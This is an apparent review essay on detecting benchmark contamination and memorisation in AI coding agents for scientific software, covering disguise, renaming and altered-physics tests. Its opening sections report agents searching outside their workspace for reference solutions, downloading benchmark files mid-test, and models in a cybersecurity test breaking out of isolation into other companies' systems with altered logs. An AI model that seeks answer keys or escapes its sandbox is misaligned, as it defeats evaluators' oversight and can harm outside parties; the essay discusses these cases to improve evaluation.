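An agent can find the answer during the test even if the model never saw it in training. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents 17 new tasks in finite element analysis, a method that calculates how an object responds to forces by dividing it into small pieces. In early runs, some agents tried to find the reference code outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated them from local copies of the solutions but left their internet access on.

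Some of those agents then downloaded files from the benchmark's public repository. It contained tasks from the researchers' earlier study, so the downloads did not necessarily include answers to the new tasks. They could still have supplied related code and shown how the benchmark's solutions are usually structured. The agents used browser tools in 30 of 510 runs, but they also downloaded material from the command line, so that figure does not capture all outside help. A simpler agent in the same study had no internet access and could not download outside material.

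In SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues searched the logs for agents trying to look up solutions. They found this in 4 of 210 attempts, and all 4 failed. They had also deleted the version history so that agents could not read later changes to the code.

Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Their logs had been altered, so an evaluator could not have relied on them as a record. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed some safeguards for that test, and a single incident does not show how common such breaches are, but it is a reason to monitor the network from outside the agent's environment.

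### Which remedy fits which kind of contamination

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to the remedy that each one needs. The examples below apply their types to scientific code:

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contains the OpenMM pull request and its fix | Keep the task private; remove copies from the training data |
| Derivative | The task is private, but the training data contains the paper behind it | Track each task's sources; write tasks that combine several sources |
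| Temporal | The model knows from later release notes how the maintainers solved the problem | Use problems that were still unsolved at the cutoff |
| Distributional | The task is new, but the training data contains many like it | Change the details without changing the skill under test; generate fresh versions |
| Acquired | The agent finds the fix online or in the version history | Remove the history, cut off the internet, read the logs and monitor the isolation |

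Keeping a task private prevents only direct contamination. This matters in science because experts often build tasks from published results. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark based on published case reports. A model that has never seen the questions may still have read every report.

Acquired contamination depends on the individual run, so benchmark developers cannot certify in advance that it won't happen. Anyone publishing a score has to report whether the agent had internet access and whether anyone read the logs. Angulo and colleagues do not consider telling the agent not to look for answers a safeguard, because this works only if the model obeys.

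Few publications report this information. Two outside reviewers examined 38 model reports, benchmark papers and independent evaluations for Angulo and colleagues. Only 5% fully described their controls for direct contamination, and none covered all five types. The reviewers often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so these figures are approximate.

### Checks on scientific benchmarks

Published contamination checks on scientific benchmarks are less extensive than those on SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues inspected every SWE-bench Science task by hand to verify its scientific requirements, its reproducibility and the validity of its evaluation. This inspection does not show whether a model remembers the fix, which is possible because all 98 repositories are on GitHub.

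An evaluator could add a contamination test to *AInsteinBench* fairly easily. Most of its tasks come from dated pull requests, so the evaluator could compare a model's performance on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. The main obstacle is the small sample, with only 244 tasks across six very different codebases.

*Matter to Mechanism* (2026) tests research questions about materials and batteries rather than code, but it also draws on published papers and acknowledges that models may have memorised them. It grades answers on their fit to the problem and their internal structure instead of comparing them with a reference. It also reports that 98% of its examples contain no rare technical terms, which it says reduces the risk of obvious memorisation. This is weak evidence, because a model can memorise a paper's argument even if the argument contains no rare terms.

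The best evidence on whether models recall scientific code comes from SWE-bench Verified, which includes Astropy, the machine learning library scikit-learn and the algebra program SymPy. The Astropy example shows that a model can memorise scientific code word for word. Less widely used programs, such as the Einstein Toolkit, probably appear less often in training data, so the rates from SWE-bench Verified may not apply to them.

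### New tasks that fit old templates

Suppose OpenMM's developers add a new force model next month and forget the correction for simulation boxes with a net charge. An evaluator writes a private task about it, confirms that the fix is newer than every model's training data, and blocks the agent's internet access. A recall probe finds no sign that the model has seen the fix. The agent then adds the missing term and passes.

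The model cannot have memorised that fix, but the agent could still have copied the usual form of the correction from another program. Angulo and colleagues call this kind of copying distributional contamination, and new or private tasks do not prevent it.

Template matching may also become more common. *POSEIDON* (2026) describes a way to turn code repositories into large numbers of training tasks for scientific agents. Training on these tasks could teach an agent real scientific skills, but it also gives the agent more templates to match. Even if clean results on every check rule out recall of the specific solution, they cannot show that the agent reasoned about the physics.

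## Changing the surface and keeping the physics

Surface changes mainly test for recall. When only the names, layout and wording change, an agent's performance should drop little if it works from the physics and more if it relies on recognising the code.

A lower pass rate on the altered task suggests that the agent relied on memory only if that task is as easy to solve as the original and contains the same information. Renaming can violate both conditions, especially in scientific code, where a name such as `viscosity` identifies a physical quantity.

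### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a repository

Besides probing what models recall of SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that gives the benchmark's repair tasks a new appearance. It works at four levels:

1. **Task description.** One language model rewords the bug report and drops details that do not affect the task. A second model checks that no requirement has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
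2. **Names.** The system collects the names that the repository gives to its own files, modules, classes and functions, leaving out names from Python and outside libraries. It splits each name into words and assigns every word a replacement. `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too.
3. **Order.** Functions, classes and methods move to random positions within their file, except where one definition has to come before another.
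4. **Code.** An agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that does the same thing, without fixing the bug.

At the second level, a translator between the agent and the real files replaces the names in everything the agent reads and restores the originals in every command it sends, so the repository needs no editing. The third and fourth levels change the files themselves, but only near the code that the reference solution touches, because rewriting whole repositories would take too many resources.

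After those edits, Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests. Tests that passed before still had to pass, and tests that exposed the bug still had to fail, which ruled out rewrites that accidentally fixed it. Human reviewers also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals. These checks are reasonable, but a rewrite could still change behaviour that no test covers, so for a physics program, an evaluator should also check the invariants before and after the rewrite.

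### What the disguise cost

Each agent attempted three disguised versions of every task, and the scores are averages over the three:

| Change | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Task description | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

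Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single change. It accounts for nearly all of the combined drop for GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and a little over half for GPT-5.4-mini.

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. This 14.4-point drop is the largest, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. If the model relied on memory, its score should drop sharply on leaked tasks, but testing this would also require its results on the other 200 tasks.

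The agents also took more actions per task. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 46 to 100. More than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and understanding the relevant code, and the rest into editing and testing.

In one task, Django was overwriting a user's own display method. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the right folder and found the faulty code almost immediately. In the disguised repository, the corresponding name was `render_%s_label`, in a folder the agent had no reason to look in first. The agent submitted the same patch in both repositories, but took 217 actions in the disguised one and 37 in the original.

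That agent could make the repair either way. After the renaming, it could no longer rely on its knowledge of where Django keeps things, and neither could a programmer with years of Django experience. A drop in performance after renaming can therefore come from losing familiarity with a codebase, even if the model has never seen the fix. Every run was also limited to 250 actions, which may have caused some of the failures.

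### Why the test needs tasks newer than the model

Renaming identifiers can make a task harder even for an agent that has never seen the repository. `QuerySet` describes a set of query results fairly well, but replacing it with `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software.

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately made SWE-bench Verified harder without changing what the programs do. It routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, placed decoys next to the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. The drop is larger than most of those from SchrodingerRepo, but much of it probably reflects the extra work these changes created.

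Chen and colleagues also applied their disguise to their 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, where a drop in the pass rate would suggest that the disguise itself makes tasks harder. The model passed 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The disguise increased its number of actions by 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

Without this control, added difficulty could have explained the whole 11.2-point drop on the older tasks. The control makes familiarity the more likely explanation for at least part of the drop. But GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and a 24% loss on the new tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which is hard to detect in a sample of 110. The control also covered only GPT-5.4-mini, not the other three models.

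Disguising new fixes from the same repositories as the old ones would also show whether the agent relies on knowledge of the repository or memory of particular fixes. If renaming lowered the pass rate on Django fixes merged after the model's training cutoff too, the agent would be relying on its knowledge of Django. If the pass rate fell only on old fixes, memory of those fixes would be the better explanation.

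### Renaming in smaller programs

Studies of short programs avoid the problem of finding the right file. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked models to predict the output of programs without running them. Everything needed for the answer is in the code, so names should not matter. They compared the original programs with four renamed versions. These are the Pass@1 results, averaged over five runs, for 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems:

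| Model | Original | Numbered names, such as `var1` | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Le and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models use names to retrieve memorised patterns. The table only partly supports this. If the meaning of the names mattered most, misleading names should do the most damage, but they lower scores by at most 5.5 points, while strings of nearly identical characters lower them by 7.5 to 23.8 points. Part of the loss therefore probably comes from the difficulty of telling variables apart.

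In a follow-up experiment, Le and colleagues tested memory more directly by giving the programs new inputs that should produce different outputs, then counting how often a model gave the old output anyway. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, five with look-alike strings and two with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were nine, five and three, while DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output. Repeating the old output is much better evidence of recall than a lower score, and here the original names seem to have triggered it. An evaluator could run the same test on a solver by changing an input and checking whether the agent returns the published result.

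Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for sudden drops in performance across eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. They altered each task in five steps of increasing strength. For tasks that start from code, each step replaced more of the variable names with random ones, and for tasks that start from a written description, it paraphrased the text more heavily. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop between neighbouring steps:

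sensitivity = max (mₖ − mₖ₊₁)

Here mₖ is the average performance at step k, and k = 0 is the original task. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and another scores 0.9, 0.78, 0.66, 0.54, 0.42, 0.3. Both end at the same level, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.6 and the second 0.12. The idea is that performance based on memorised answers drops abruptly once the task no longer looks familiar, while performance based on more general knowledge declines gradually.

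The results give this idea mixed support. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above the other models. Its training data included APPS, so memorization is a plausible cause. But the data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder's score there did not stand out in the same way.

The scores are also low on Defects4J, a well-known collection of Java bugs that many researchers suspected had leaked. They were between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to generalise from these bugs. They also acknowledge that a model that has seen an example very many times may tolerate small changes to it, which would hide the memorisation. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model may simply lack the knowledge to solve the altered task.

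### Names that carry physics

A good name helps a programmer find and understand code, and in a solver it can also identify a physical quantity and therefore the laws it obeys. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models use this information, testing them on numerical prediction instead of code.

One of their 25 controlled tasks concerns how far a beam bends under a load. For a rectangular beam of width b and depth h, the deflection is proportional to

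1 / (b h³)

In every example given to the models, the beam's width and depth were equal, so it was impossible to tell from the numbers which of the two the formula cubes. The models then had to predict the deflection of beams with unequal dimensions. Deflection is proportional to 1/(width × depth³), which is 1/8 for a beam 1 unit wide and 2 deep. Swapping the two dimensions gives 1/2, so the beam bends four times as far.

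Across the 25 tasks, the models generally predicted the relation that the input names implied. When Ma and colleagues swapped the names of the two inputs, the predictions switched to the opposite relation in 68.6% of 2,500 paired trials. With neutral descriptions, the models favored neither relation overall. The models could not have got the answer from the examples, so the names must have prompted them to use what they knew about beams.

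The effect also appeared in 20 real scientific datasets. With five examples to learn from, adding the correct names raised the median R², a measure of how well predictions track the true values, by 0.343. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns reduced the gain to 0.046. Correct names helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. Memory of the datasets cannot explain the gains on the six that came out after all five models' training cutoffs. Even if all seven exceptions were among those 30 combinations, names still helped in the other 23.

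So removing the names can lower a model's score by removing its access to physics, which a test of domain reasoning should preserve. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) labelled the variables in their main experiments A, B and C to stop models from relying on domain knowledge.

The same ambiguity arises in studies of equation discovery. *LLM-ACES* (2026) replaced the names of systems and variables in a set of differential equations with generic labels, which made the equations harder for a model to recover from data. The paper attributes this to weaker memorisation shortcuts. But a physicist who sees the name "pendulum" can also infer that the equation probably has a sine term, so losing that information could have had the same effect.

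A name matters less when the code already determines the answer. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on completing short functions after removing the description of what each function should do. Neutral names changed Pass@1 by less than five points in either direction, while names borrowed from an unrelated function lowered it by 11 to 29 points. In a separate test, models had to infer a variable's type, such as a number or a list, from code that fully determined it. Changing the variable's name in that test changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points.

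Misleading names did little damage to output prediction but a lot to code completion, partly because a program's output follows from its code, whereas the missing half of a function depends on what the function is for. Repairing a solver is closer to completion. Because the code is wrong, an agent cannot determine the correct equation from it, and the names may be the best remaining evidence of what the developers intended.

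The original names can also mislead a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model described the range of values a function could return. When the parameters were called `max` and `min`, the model wrongly assumed about 87% of the time that the range ended at `max`. When they were called `range` and `offset`, it made this mistake about 20% of the time. Renaming can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so an unchanged average may hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

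### One solver function in three versions

An evaluator can separate recognition of the code from use of the physics by renaming the variables while still supplying their physical meanings. Suppose the task is to repair this function, which calculates how friction within a fluid evens out its speed:

```
def smooth_flow(speed, viscosity, density, dx, dt):
    bend = (speed[2:] - 2*speed[1:-1] + speed[:-2]) / dx**2
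    speed[1:-1] += dt * viscosity * density * bend
    return speed
```

The correct equation is

∂u/∂t = (μ/ρ) ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the speed, μ the viscosity and ρ the density. A denser fluid has more inertia, so its speed changes more slowly. The code multiplies by the density when it should divide. At a density of 1 the mistake has no effect. With a viscosity of 4 and a density of 2, the code uses a coefficient of 8 instead of 2.

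The evaluator prepares three versions and gives each one a glossary with the physical meaning and units of every argument:

| Version | Faulty line | What the glossary says |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `speed[1:-1] += dt * viscosity * density * bend` | `viscosity` is the viscosity in Pa·s; `density` is the density in kg/m³ |
| Neutral | `a[1:-1] += e * b * c * g` | `b` is the viscosity in Pa·s; `c` is the density in kg/m³ |
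| Misleading | `speed[1:-1] += dt * density * viscosity * bend` | `density` is the viscosity in Pa·s; `viscosity` is the density in kg/m³ |

The misleading version swaps the two names but not the values. All three versions behave identically as long as the rest of the program passes the arguments by position. The evaluator can confirm this with the same check as in SchrodingerRepo: the test at a density of 1 passes and the test at a density of 2 fails.

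An agent can solve every version from the units. Viscosity divided by density has units of m²/s, which is what the equation needs, while their product does not. The comparisons then isolate different things:

The original code and the neutral version, which replaces its names with letters, contain the same physics, so a lower score on the neutral version suggests that the agent was relying on familiar names. The drop could also come from the effort of looking up what each letter means. To measure that effort, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with newly written functions that no model has seen. Memory is not the explanation if the score drops just as much on those functions.

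Comparing the neutral version with and without the glossary requires a fourth run and measures how much the agent uses the physical meanings. Without the glossary, `b` and `c` are interchangeable in the faulty line, so even a perfect physicist would have to guess which one to divide by and would be right half the time. An evaluator who compared the original only with the version without the glossary could easily attribute failures to the agent having no familiar code to recall, when they were caused by missing information.

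In the misleading version, unlike the neutral one, the names conflict with the glossary. An agent that trusts the names will write `viscosity / density`, which in this version divides the density by the viscosity and gives a coefficient of 0.5. That value shows that the agent failed because it trusted the names, which a lower pass rate alone would not show.

Models can sometimes correct a wrong physical name. In single runs reported in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used the arithmetic signs in the code to correct names such as `attraction` for a repulsive force. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) notes that misleading names can also give human readers a false picture of a program. Failing only the version with misleading names is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot reason about the physics.

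Each of these comparisons would need many functions from different fields. The evaluator should report the results for each version separately, because averaging them would combine the effects of recognition, missing information and misplaced trust in names.

Even an agent that passes all three versions may have matched a template. The expression `a[2:] - 2*a[1:-1] + a[:-2]` is the standard way to code a second derivative, whatever the variable is called. If an evaluator renamed everything in an Ewald solver except the library function `erfc`, an agent could still recognise the method.

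## Changing the physics and keeping the surface

Changing the physics is the opposite of renaming, because the code looks almost the same but the usual version is now wrong. The evaluator can work out in advance what the usual version would return, so a wrong answer can indicate whether the agent reproduced that version.

The table gives an example of each kind of change. A regime is the range of conditions in which an approximation holds. Both rod examples use the heated rod from earlier, with D = 0.1 and a starting temperature of sin(πx), and give the temperature at the middle of the rod at t = 1.

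| Change | Example | Familiar code gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gravity weakens as r^(−2.5) instead of r^(−2), and a circular orbit becomes four times wider | Period 8 times longer | Period 11.3 times longer |
| Term | The rod also loses heat along its length, at a rate of 0.5u | 0.373 | 0.226 |
| Boundary condition | The ends of the rod are insulated instead of staying at zero | 0.373 | 0.645 |
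| Regime | A particle of mass m moves at 80% of the speed of light, c | Kinetic energy of 0.32mc² | Kinetic energy of 0.67mc² |

Only the change to gravity describes a fictional world. The other changes describe real physics under less familiar conditions, so they are easier to defend as test questions but more likely to have templates of their own.

### A planet under a different force

Suppose a star attracts a planet with a force per unit mass of k/r^p, where r is the distance and k sets the strength. On a circular orbit, this attraction must equal the acceleration that keeps the planet turning:

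v²/r = k/r^p

The speed v is therefore √k · r^((1−p)/2). The period T is the circumference divided by the speed:

T = 2πr/v = (2π/√k) · r^((p+1)/2)

Real gravity has p = 2, so the period grows as r^1.5, which is Kepler's third law. Moving the planet from r = 1 to r = 4 multiplies the period by 4^1.5, or 8. If p is 2.5, the exponent becomes 1.75 and the period grows by a factor of 11.3, but code that reproduces Kepler's law still returns 8.

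A test at r = 1 would miss the error, because 1 raised to any power is 1. At r = 4, different mistakes give different numbers. An agent that uses the force's exponent as the period's exponent gets 4^2.5, or 32. One that forgets to divide by r in the acceleration gets 22.6. Both agents fail the test, but not because they recited Kepler's law.

An answer of 11.3 doesn't prove that the agent reasoned about the physics either. Mechanics textbooks derive the general formula for any p, so the agent could have a template for it.

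### From altered arithmetic to altered physics

The method comes from studies of language models on tasks with changed rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models familiar tasks in an unfamiliar form, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of the familiar 89. The models of the time usually did worse under the changed rules. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that a model had understood the new rule, since a model that missed it would fail even if it could do the reasoning.

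*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) applies the idea to physics, using invented worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The paper describes these worlds in everyday language, without modern physics terms, so the familiar wording is gone as well as the familiar laws.

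### NewtonBench

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered 12 well-known laws from different areas of physics to make 108 new ones. Each altered law appears in three experimental set-ups, for a total of 324 tasks. The changes build on each other. Gravity, for example, starts as Gm₁m₂/r², and one series of changes gives:

- Easy: G′m₁m₂/r^1.5
- Medium: G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5
- Hard: G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5

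The agent has to find the law by experiment. It chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the result. It gets up to ten rounds of at most 20 measurements each, then submits a formula as a Python function. The formula counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever the value of the constant. In the simplest set-up, the agent measures the unknown quantity directly. In the others, it has to infer the quantity from other measurements, such as the speed of sound from the time an echo takes.

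Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models. GPT-5 found the right form in 72.9% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.0%, while the three models without an extended reasoning phase scored below 10%. GPT-5's score fell from 92.4% on easy laws in the simplest set-up to 29.9% on hard laws in the most complex one. Much of that drop came from the set-up rather than from unfamiliar physics, since GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the same hard laws when it could measure the quantity directly.

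Models that received no measurements scored zero, so recall alone does not solve these tasks. Without data, GPT-4.1 still answered 35.1% of the questions on an older benchmark that rearranges real laws, for example by asking for the mass in a formula that usually gives the energy. Rearranging a law leaves the physics the same, so a model that remembers the original can do the algebra.

In some failures, the model clearly reverts to familiar physics. In one gravity task, GPT-4.1 measured a force of 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 8. Doubling the distance reduced the force by a factor of 2.83, or 2^1.5, whereas an inverse-square law would give a factor of 4. GPT-4.1 submitted the inverse-square law anyway. When given a Python interpreter, it tested that law against its data, detected the mismatch and found the exponent of 1.5.

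The interpreter raised GPT-4.1's average from 5.3% to 16.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48.3% to 37.6%. In a task about heat, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the unusual exponent of 2.5 without the interpreter. With it, the model ruled out several simple formulas and then submitted the textbook law, which its own data had already contradicted. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used the tool to refine an early guess and stopped exploring, though they describe their evidence as correlational. The result matters for coding agents because they almost always have such tools.

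Later scores are available for three smaller or faster models. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, ran each model in a simple loop of reasoning and experiment, then with a system that keeps a record of hypotheses and the evidence for and against them:

| Model | Simple loop | With the record of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% |
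| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% |

They also read 243 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's attempts. In the simple loop, the model recognised evidence against a hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway in 15.7% of attempts, and the record of hypotheses reduced this to 9.5%. A more common error, at 25.1%, was claiming something its data did not support. A low score on altered laws can therefore come from careless use of evidence as well as keeping to a familiar law.

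### Controlling what the agent knows

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, took a different approach. They left the laws alone and varied how much the agent knows about the problem. PhysGym has 97 physics problems, and in each one the agent can run up to 100 experiments to find an equation. Each level removes more information:

| Information given | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
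|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem, meanings of the variables and their usual names | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Meanings and names | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Names only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| None of these | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

With the full description, an agent can in principle derive the equation without any experiments. At the last level, it sees only labels such as `var_1` and has to rely on data. On the problems they solved, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini used two to three times as many experiments at the last level as at the first. On problems with ten or more variables, they succeeded only with the full description.

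These models are now old, but the design is still useful. As with renaming, the drop from 66.0% to 30.9% could come from losing either a cue for a template or information that a physicist would use. On some problems, however, a model succeeded at a lower level of information and failed at a higher one.

### What newer models do

The strongest recent models usually follow the evidence when the law changes, but they seldom recover the exact law. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each real law with an altered one under the same experimental conditions. It uses 20 laws from the history of science and 24 relations from papers published after the models' stated training cutoffs. For Kepler's law, the first alteration changes the exponent from 1.5 to 1, and a later one makes the size and shape of the orbit affect the period jointly.

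The table gives results for GPT-6 Astra when it had to find the law without a list of candidates. Predictions for inputs the agent has not tried count as accurate if every one falls within a set tolerance.

| Laws and observations | Accurate predictions, real law | Accurate predictions, altered law | Exact formula, real law | Exact formula, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, none | 56.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 0% |
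| Historical, four chosen in advance | 100% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Historical, chosen by the agent | 100% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 1.7% |
| Recent, chosen by the agent | 100% | 98.6% | 19.4% | 16.7% |

GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered historical laws accurately in 95.0% of attempts when it chose its own experiments. An agent that kept using the real laws could not have done this, because Zhao and colleagues confirmed that each real law fails on its altered version. The 1.7% for exact formulas is one success in 60 attempts.

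Zhao and colleagues argue that familiarity with the real laws holds the models back. The recent relations give this some support, since they were less familiar to begin with and altering them barely changed the score. But the altered historical laws are also more complicated than the originals, and the two sets use different kinds of alteration. When the agent could choose between the real and the altered formula, it predicted accurately in every attempt at the altered historical laws, so it does accept an unfamiliar law when given one. They also note that strong models tend to fit a polynomial to the data. The polynomial can predict accurately within the tested range without being the right formula, but a solver built on it could fail outside that range.

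Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used less familiar material in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, adding new terms to formulas from 118 current research problems. An answer earned half marks for the published formula and full marks for the complete altered one, so an agent that always recited the published formula would score 50%. GPT-6 scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, while 11 of the 14 models scored about 52% or less. An average near 50% does not prove that a model was reciting, because a mix of complete successes and complete failures can produce the same average.

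### Altered physics in code

All of these benchmarks test whether an agent can discover a law from data, not whether it can repair scientific software. In a repair, the agent usually knows the law or can read it in the documentation, and has to work out what it implies for each part of the program. An agent could do this well even if it is poor at choosing experiments. It could also discover the law but then update only one of several places where the code depends on it.

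Several coding benchmarks come closer by varying the physical conditions in their hidden tests, but they keep the physical law the same. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) asks coding agents to write programs that reconstruct a moving scene, then changes the physics inside the finished program. For instance, if a ball knocks a target over, the check removes the contact between them and reruns the scene. The target should then stay still. If it falls anyway, the program has only reproduced the motion. This is a good test of whether the finished program depends on the right physics, but the agent does not have to write code for an unfamiliar law. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) hides some of a program's variables and asks models what the program would have done under different conditions, which tests reasoning about code rather than physics.

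None of these gives an agent working scientific software, changes a law and asks for the rest of the program to follow. The orbit example shows how an evaluator could build such a task. The agent receives a small orbit simulator written for ordinary gravity and an instruction that the attraction now falls as r^(−2.5). Four parts of the code have to change:

| Part of the program | Original | Correct after the change |
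|---|---|---|
| Force per unit mass | k/r² | k/r^2.5 |
| Potential energy per unit mass | −k/r | −k/(1.5r^1.5) |
| Speed on a circular orbit | √(k/r) | √(k/r^1.5) |
| Period of a circular orbit | 2π√(r³/k) | 2π√(r^3.5/k) |

The instruction gives only the first line. The others follow from it, but searching for the exponent 2 would not find them all. The potential energy is the hardest to get by analogy, because changing only the power gives −k/r^1.5 and leaves out the factor of 1.5.

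An energy conservation test can expose a partial repair, in which the agent changes the force but keeps the old potential. With k = 1, an object released from rest at r = 4 reaches r = 1 with a kinetic energy of 0.583 per unit mass under the new force. Its total energy per unit mass is −0.083 at both points if the potential is correct, but falls from −0.250 to −0.417 if the agent kept the old one. The evaluator can run the same test on the original simulator with p = 2, where the old code passes. Changing the force law differs from planting a sign error in a solver, which breaks the code without changing the correct answer.

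### Objections to altered physics

A lower score on the altered problem could reflect the extra work, since an agent can recall Kepler's law but has to derive the altered version. A fair comparison needs a real problem with the same derivation but a less famous answer, such as a charged particle circling a long charged wire, where the attraction falls as 1/r. Here p = 1, so moving from r = 1 to r = 4 multiplies the period by 4. An agent that gets this right and still answers 8 for p = 2.5 can do the algebra, so difficulty is a poor explanation for its mistake. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a simpler control, a scene with ordinary physics, alongside scenes that each change one law.

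The evaluator should also count how often the wrong answer is the familiar one, 8. If the problem is merely difficult, the errors should vary, but an agent reciting familiar code should repeatedly answer 8.

Another risk is that the changed task becomes ambiguous. Under ordinary gravity, a planet on an oval orbit returns to its starting point after each revolution. With p = 2.5 it generally does not, so "period" could mean the time for one full turn or the time between two closest approaches. The task has to specify a circular orbit or define "period".

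Zheng and colleagues prove in *NewtonBench* that a finite number of noise-free measurements can identify each law. But the proof assumes that some set of measurements distinguishes all the candidate laws, which is a large part of what a sceptic would want to know. It also doesn't show that ten rounds are enough.

Altered laws can also be physically inconsistent, and then the test may penalise good reasoning. One of the altered heat laws in *NewtonBench* is

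Q = k′(A + ΔT)/d²

Here A is an area and ΔT is a temperature difference, and square metres cannot be added to degrees. Zheng and colleagues say that all their laws are dimensionally coherent because they adjust the units of the constant, but no choice of units for k′ makes this sum valid. A physicist who checked the units would therefore reject the correct answer. The researchers do acknowledge that some of the laws may be implausible in the real universe.

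As a control, the evaluator should alter one basic assumption and derive everything else from it. In the orbit task, the evaluator can change the potential energy and derive the force, speed and period from it. Energy is still conserved, and so is angular momentum, because the force still points at the star. The evaluator should also keep p below 3, because above that a circular orbit is unstable and rounding errors would eventually ruin a correct simulation. Huang and colleagues similarly screen each altered formula for scientific validity before using it.

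The last objection is that going back to real physics may be a sensible response to an odd prompt. A developer who found an exponent of 2.5 in a gravity code would suspect a typing error, and many users would want an agent to correct it. The agent needed to distrust the documentation in the Misner wormhole task but needs to trust the instruction here, and it can't know which is right unless the prompt specifies it. *NewtonBench* warns twice in its prompt that the laws may differ from those of our universe. The prompt for a repair task should go further and state the new law, that the change is deliberate, and that it takes priority over older comments in the code. An evaluator could also run the task without that statement. If the agent returns 8 only in that version, it was probably correcting what looked like a mistake.

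### Checking that the agent understood the change

An agent can overlook even a clear instruction. The evaluator can check for this with a question that depends on the new rule but needs no derivation. For addition in base 9, the evaluator could ask which number follows 28 (the answer is 30). For the orbit, the evaluator could ask how much weaker the attraction is at r = 4 than at r = 1. It is 32 times weaker with p = 2.5 and 16 times weaker with real gravity.

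| Force at r = 4 | Growth in the period | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times weaker | 11.3 | The agent understood the rule and applied it |
| 32 times weaker | 8 | It understood the rule but used the familiar formula |
| 16 times weaker | 8 | It missed or rejected the new rule |
| 32 times weaker | Anything else | It probably made a mistake in the derivation |

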